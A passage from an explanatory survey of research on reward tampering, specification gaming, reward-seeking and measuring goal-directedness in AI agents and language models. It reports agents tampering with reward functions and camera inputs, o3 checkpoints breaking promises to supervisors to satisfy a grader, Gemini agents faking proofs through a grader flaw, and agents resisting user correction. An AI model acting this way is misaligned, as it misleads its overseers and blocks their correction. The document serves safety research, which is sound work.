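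Specification gaming requires neither. The boat program used the scoring rule as written, but the rule was a poor measure of racing. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind post by Victoria Krakovna, Everitt and others, uses the term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The boundary between gaming and tampering is not sharp, and the 2021 paper describes input tampering as a special kind of gaming. What counts as tampering also depends on the designers' intentions, since nothing in the grid makes two of its tiles a reward function.

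The paper works out the best behaviour for several designs:

| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward from whatever function is in place at each step | Sets a and b to 1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, anticipating changes | Future states as scored by today's function, knowing that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
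| Current function, ignoring changes | The same, but it plans as if its later actions would also follow today's function | Passes the user, accepts the correction, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The intended reward, which it infers from what the user tells it | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The standard agent would receive an observed reward of 2 for one diamond and one rock, although the intended reward is 0. The causal influence diagram has a path from the agent's action through the later reward function to its reward, so by the path test the agent may have an incentive to tamper.

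An agent that judges the future by its current reward function gains nothing by switching to one that gives more reward. If it anticipates changes to the function, it has reason to prevent them, because it would stop collecting rocks once corrected. If it ignores changes, it has no reason to prevent the correction or seek it out, and in this grid it gets corrected because the user is standing in its way. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. They suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes and some forms of Sarsa may anticipate them, much as these algorithms respond differently when people override their actions.

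The results for these two designs rest on assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might rewrite it to convince others that it will cooperate.
- It is state-based, meaning that it scores what happens in the world and not which reward function is in place.
- It reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores changes doesn't need this assumption.

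Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of using the current function to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Daniel Filan and others concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent judges the future by its current utility function and anticipates the effects of modifying itself. The agent that collects rocks in the grid uses this design. The design keeps an agent's goals stable, which is good only if the designers specified the goals correctly.

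*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Everitt and Hutter, proposed a forerunner of direct learning. The agent would use reward as evidence about a utility function, and a constraint on its actions would remove the incentive to corrupt that evidence. A direct learner never observes the intended reward, so the designers must specify how the user's behaviour relates to it. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The agent also has reason to seek more information about what the user wants, and in later work Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. They suggest combining the designs, so that the agent learns the intended reward but ignores possible changes to the learning process. The user could then switch that process off without the agent resisting.

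Input tampering needs a different remedy. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and it earns the most reward by covering its view with them and going to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues adopt Bill Hibbard's proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that knows it has taped up a picture doesn't believe it has found a diamond. This works only if the reward function can read those beliefs and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. The agent might also protect its world model from updates, since a new model could represent the same beliefs differently. The remedy is again to have the agent plan as if the model will not change.

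### An experiment with movable rewards

The rocks-and-diamonds analysis describes ideal agents. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which Everitt co-wrote, introduces a simulated three-dimensional world for studying learning systems. The reward in this world is a physical object. In one task the agent collects apples, and the distance between two blocks stores its reward. Pushing one block falsifies the reading temporarily, while pushing the other falsifies it permanently.

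A companion paper by largely the same team, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), tested a remedy there. A supervisor scores how good an action is overall, including its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent's policy independently draws two actions. The agent carries out one, the supervisor scores the other, and training uses only that score.

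Suppose the supervisor gives a score of 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An ordinary agent gets 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose a decoupled agent tampers half the time. The extra 10 arrives on half of all steps, regardless of which action the supervisor is scoring. Working therefore gets an average score of 6 and tampering 5, so training favours working.

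In the experiments, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided it and still performed well on the task. The supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering, which is an advantage if a capable agent might find ways to tamper that nobody has thought of.

But the proof assumes that tampering raises or lowers every score by the same amount. An assistant that persuaded its user to approve of addictive games in particular would violate this. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption. They also used an artificial approval signal that correctly reflected long-term consequences, which human supervisors often can't foresee.

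### Do trained systems pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that a trained system need not pursue reward. Reward strengthens whatever behaviour preceded it. A robot rewarded for picking up litter may end up seeking litter, with no concept of reward and so no reason to tamper with it.

In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues partly answer this objection by defining a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal. They leave aside whether training produces such an agent, so their conclusions about tampering apply only to agents that do optimise reward. Turner's objection applies less to decoupled approval, because that method concerns which behaviour training strengthens. If a system stumbles on tampering while exploring, ordinary training will reinforce it whether or not the system understands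 why its score went up.

The best evidence on whether real systems pursue reward comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It measured how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Telling a model in a prompt what the grader rewards is unreliable, since the model may recognise a test. The researchers instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards one way of writing code and that users prefer another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy uses the style it learned the grader rewards more often than the other copy does, the model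 is favouring the grader's preference over the users'.

They applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law as training went on. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

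In another test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents had this the other way round. At an early checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

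The method also gave plausible results on models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred code from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues note that a model can also cheat out of narrow habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader.

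The study doesn't refute Turner's point that training need not produce a reward-seeker, but it makes it hard to assume that training won't produce one. Its main result comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose. A model that does what its grader rewards has the kind of objective that Everitt's analysis assumes, but it is not yet tampering with the grader.

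A case Google DeepMind reported in September 2026 shows why Everitt's distinctions matter. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents had solved 37 legitimately when one found a flaw in the grader. It could redefine notation so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true while the visible text stayed the same. Within half an hour, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34.

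This is better described as specification gaming than as tampering, because the agents were free to write their own submissions and the grader's rules failed to exclude this trick. The agents left the grader as it was, so they did not tamper with the reward function. One could call the trick input tampering, because the new notation broke the usual link between the text the grader checked and the claim it was supposed to verify. The forum user skybrian, in *a case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, quotes the DeepMind researchers using the term "specification gaming" and citing the 2020 post.

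Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that 14 agents cheated, 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed the flaw. Five of the 14 hesitated at first, then joined in after seeing others cheat without penalty and take the remaining problems. All the agents ran the same model, so its training alone didn't determine which of them would cheat. Protecting the grader from alteration would not have helped, because Everitt's remedies for tampering still need a reward function that can tell a real proof from a fake one.

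## What makes a system an agent, and how strongly do language models pursue goals?

Incentive analysis starts from a diagram in which someone has already marked the decisions and objectives. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), including Everitt, asked how to find these nodes by experiment. They defined an agent as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

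### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding it and 0 for missing it:

choice → position → cheese found

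The mouse goes right because it then finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it goes left.

Kenton and colleagues use a mechanised graph, which has a "mechanism" node for the rule behind each variable. Everitt later applied the same kind of graph to decision theories. In the mouse example, the rules are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. An experimenter changes one rule, runs enough trials for the mouse to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes too. Secretly moving the cheese in a single trial would not test this, because the mouse could not adapt to the move.

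If the cheese is now on the left 90% of the time, the mouse goes left. If the cheese stays mostly on the right but the mouse slips 75% of the time, it also goes left, because this now usually takes it to the right. Its policy responds to both rules, and two further experiments show why:

- The experimenter makes finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Nothing lies downstream of finding the cheese, so that node must be the objective.
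- The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse stops responding to the cheese's location as well. It had been adapting for the sake of what its choice would bring about, so the choice is a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right diagram if, among other conditions, agents respond optimally to every change and experimenters can change the rules at will. That is rarely realistic outside a simulation.

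The procedure can also expose a badly drawn diagram. According to a post about the paper, also called *Discovering Agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis in 2019. His example was a system with an actor and a critic, like the one described earlier. If the modeller marks only the critic as an agent, the diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. The experiments would reveal two agents, because the actor changes its policy when the critic's scoring changes. Marking both as agents corrects the diagram, but according to the post, somebody still has to develop an incentive test for what they do jointly.

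Under this definition, a reinforcement learning policy generally isn't an agent by itself, because it usually stops changing once training ends. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Similarly, a thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Language models are harder to classify because, although their weights are usually fixed after training too, they can read in a prompt that circumstances have changed and act differently, as GPT-4 did when its user said that an ambulance was coming.

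The weak point is the distinction between rules and ordinary variables. A reader of the post objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event, which blurs the distinction. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues add that one can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism nodes, and that the 2022 procedure finds an agent only in the drawing with them. They also wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

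### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Their measure builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. It compares a prediction that assumes the system pursues a given objective with one that assumes it picks among its options at random.

The first prediction has to allow for incompetence, since a clumsy mouse may still want cheese. For each level of expected utility the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) uses whichever of these policies predicts the behaviour best:

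MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D | observations) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here π* is one of the predicting policies, and D is a decision with k options. The sum runs over all decisions, and the average is over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predicting policy also does so 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure detects any systematic relation to the objective. Longer tasks allow higher scores, since every decision adds evidence.

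MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. They enlarged the goal area from one square to four and each time measured an agent that acted optimally:

| Squares in the goal area | Score for the actual objective | Score for the best-fitting objective found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
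| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal area is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to get there. The second score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and an objective that rewards only those squares explains its route well.

The paper also proves a theorem about instrumental goals. If an agent's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. An evaluator can therefore look for evidence of long-term goals in their short-term effects, but the same result makes it hard to tell whether the agent pursues the intermediate outcome as a means or as an end.

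The score depends heavily on which variables the evaluator chooses. Any system that acts predictably looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. If the evaluator overlooks the system's actual goal, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also mixes motivation with ability, so a mouse with a poor sense of smell scores the same as one with little interest in cheese.

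### Do language models try their hardest?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full capability − random result)

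A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly.

To estimate those abilities, they split each task into subtasks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors from that test to simulate which two blocks it would choose if it measured every block equally carefully.

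For example, with four blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model's measuring errors would limit it to 16.8 cm, but it actually averages 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

The other three tasks ask for two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model knows the blocks' heights and only has to name the best arrangement. In the second, it must also build the towers, despite random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. In the third, it must also measure the heights itself. Everitt and colleagues ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks on eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet.

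Most of the models performed worse than their abilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks with measuring, but the gap was too small to be certain.

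The score differed from plain success. No model built the equal towers perfectly from known heights, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on that task because they built about as well as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect in the building test but no better than the others on the full task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. As a further check, the researchers had the models build a tower of 15 blocks that fell partway through. Willingness to rebuild it mostly matched the ranking, except among the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement, the model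 performed far below what its abilities allowed.

An alternative explanation is that models get worse as a conversation grows longer. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main cause. The method still assumes that models put more effort into small tasks than large ones, and that they know how to combine the steps. The logs supported the second assumption, although on three of the tasks some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

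The ranking is a poor guide to the models in use in late 2026. The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, and the GPT and Claude versions date from between January 2024 and February 2025. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, because these models kept making up the environment's replies. The test covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model may pursue that goal weakly because training taught it to keep its answers short, or because it pursues another goal more strongly, such as doing what its grader rewards.

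### What a capable agent must know

Everitt helped prove two theorems about what an agent must have learned if it performs well. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the one already mentioned, about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. In this theorem, the agent knows what has changed, and its choices reveal both the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility.

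The method is to find the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly predicting whether a lawn will be wet, and the lawn is wet on 80% of days when somebody has switched the sprinkler on by hand. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the agent that somebody will dry the lawn with probability m, and gradually raises m. The agent switches from "wet" to "dry" at m = 0.375, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The observer can calculate the 80% from this switching point. Repeating the process with the sprinkler off shows whether the sprinkler affects how often the lawn is wet.

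If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model and may miss weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the best choice depends on the environment but the agent's choice doesn't affect it, such as diagnosing a patient. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to problems where the agent's choice does affect the environment, such as steering a robot. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, a more demanding condition that few real systems meet.

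Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that do act on their environment. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal may consist of up to n steps in sequence, and the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The observer can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

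√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5, an agent that handles goals of 51 steps perfectly gives an estimate within 0.10 of the true probability. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the estimate is within 0.14. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs an accurate model to perform this well on long goals. The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their true probability, so an agent may do well by this standard and still have a poor model of unlikely accidents.

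To get the estimate, the observer has the agent choose between two incompatible goals, such as making a door open at most 20 times in 50 attempts or making it open more than 20 times. The choice shows which outcome the agent finds more likely, and varying the threshold narrows down the probability that the door opens. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

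The theorem has an exception for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. They can act optimally without a world model, and nobody can extract one from their behaviour. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of that state.

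"World model" here means only an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each state. Elsewhere the term covers anything from video generators to learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains this estimate, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

Pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with a new environment. Suppose a greenhouse robot sees the temperature and a thermometer reading rise and fall together. To reach any goal in that greenhouse, it only has to know how its actions change the two. It doesn't need to know whether the temperature drives the reading or the reading drives the temperature, and it usually can't tell from the probabilities alone. But if somebody warms the thermometer with a match, the robot needs to know which drives which, or it may open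 the windows on a cold day.

### What behaviour leaves open

These theorems rely on watching an agent under many goals or many changes, but an evaluator has usually seen it in only a few situations and wants to know what it will do in another. Bellot and colleagues, whose paper includes the test for ruling out an action, show how little an evaluator may be able to infer from such evidence. They assume that the AI maximises its expected utility according to an internal model that correctly predicts the effects of the AI's actions in the original environment.

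In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the patients observed so far, A works for 40% and B for 60%. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. The AI may believe that A will work for 20% of these patients and B for 80%, and so choose B. Or it may believe that A will work for 80% and B for 40%, and so choose A. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done, so the hospital could not find out which one the AI has by collecting more data from the original patients.

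Without other information, evaluators can rule out the AI choosing A only if two shares of all patients add up to more than 1. The first is the share who had healthy blood pressure and did well on B, and the second is the share who had healthy blood pressure and did badly on A. Here the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, because just 40% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, so evaluators cannot rule out A. Prediction works best for situations that were already common in the old environment, although evaluators need it most for new ones. Bellot and colleagues also prove that evaluators cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its own decisions fair or harmful.

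### Are goals in the system or in the observer's model?

These theorems all take the goal or the utility as given, so none of them can be used to identify an agent's goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse is in a maze without cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. In another, the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Every policy achieves the same utility in both cases, so the 2024 measure gives every policy a score of 0. This is sensible because the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence about whether it is pursuing a goal.

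Rajcic and Søgaard's point about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may or may not still come if it could eat the cheese only later. These goals would produce the same behaviour in the maze but different behaviour elsewhere. A second mouse makes goals even harder to identify. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. Game theory can represent this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. They also accept that the 2025 method of Everitt and colleagues could ease some of these problems, because it estimates capability separately.

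MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded part of this, describing their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a system's goals. The score is good enough for comparing two versions of a model on the same test, but it would be an unreliable basis for a legal limit on goal-directedness, since a developer could lower the score by choosing different variables.

Looking inside the system might help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may behave well while doing so serves that objective. The paper therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues likewise hoped to apply their measure to a network's hidden states.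 Rajcic and Søgaard reply that internal tests have the same problem of precision, because researchers must still decide which goals to look for.

Developers could also avoid some of these difficulties by building systems that pursue goals less. Everitt and colleagues suggest that language models may not be best understood as agents, or that developers could at least give them fewer agentic properties where the situation allows. The world-model theorems are compatible with this, because they show that capable agents need world models but not that every system with a world model is an agent. Richens and colleagues mention proposals for passive "oracles" that make predictions but take no actions. A good measure of goal-directedness would help developers build less agentic systems, but it would also help anyone who wanted to train more goal-directed ones. Everitt and colleagues published their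 measure anyway, reasoning that developers already have plenty of incentives and opportunities to make systems more goal-directed.
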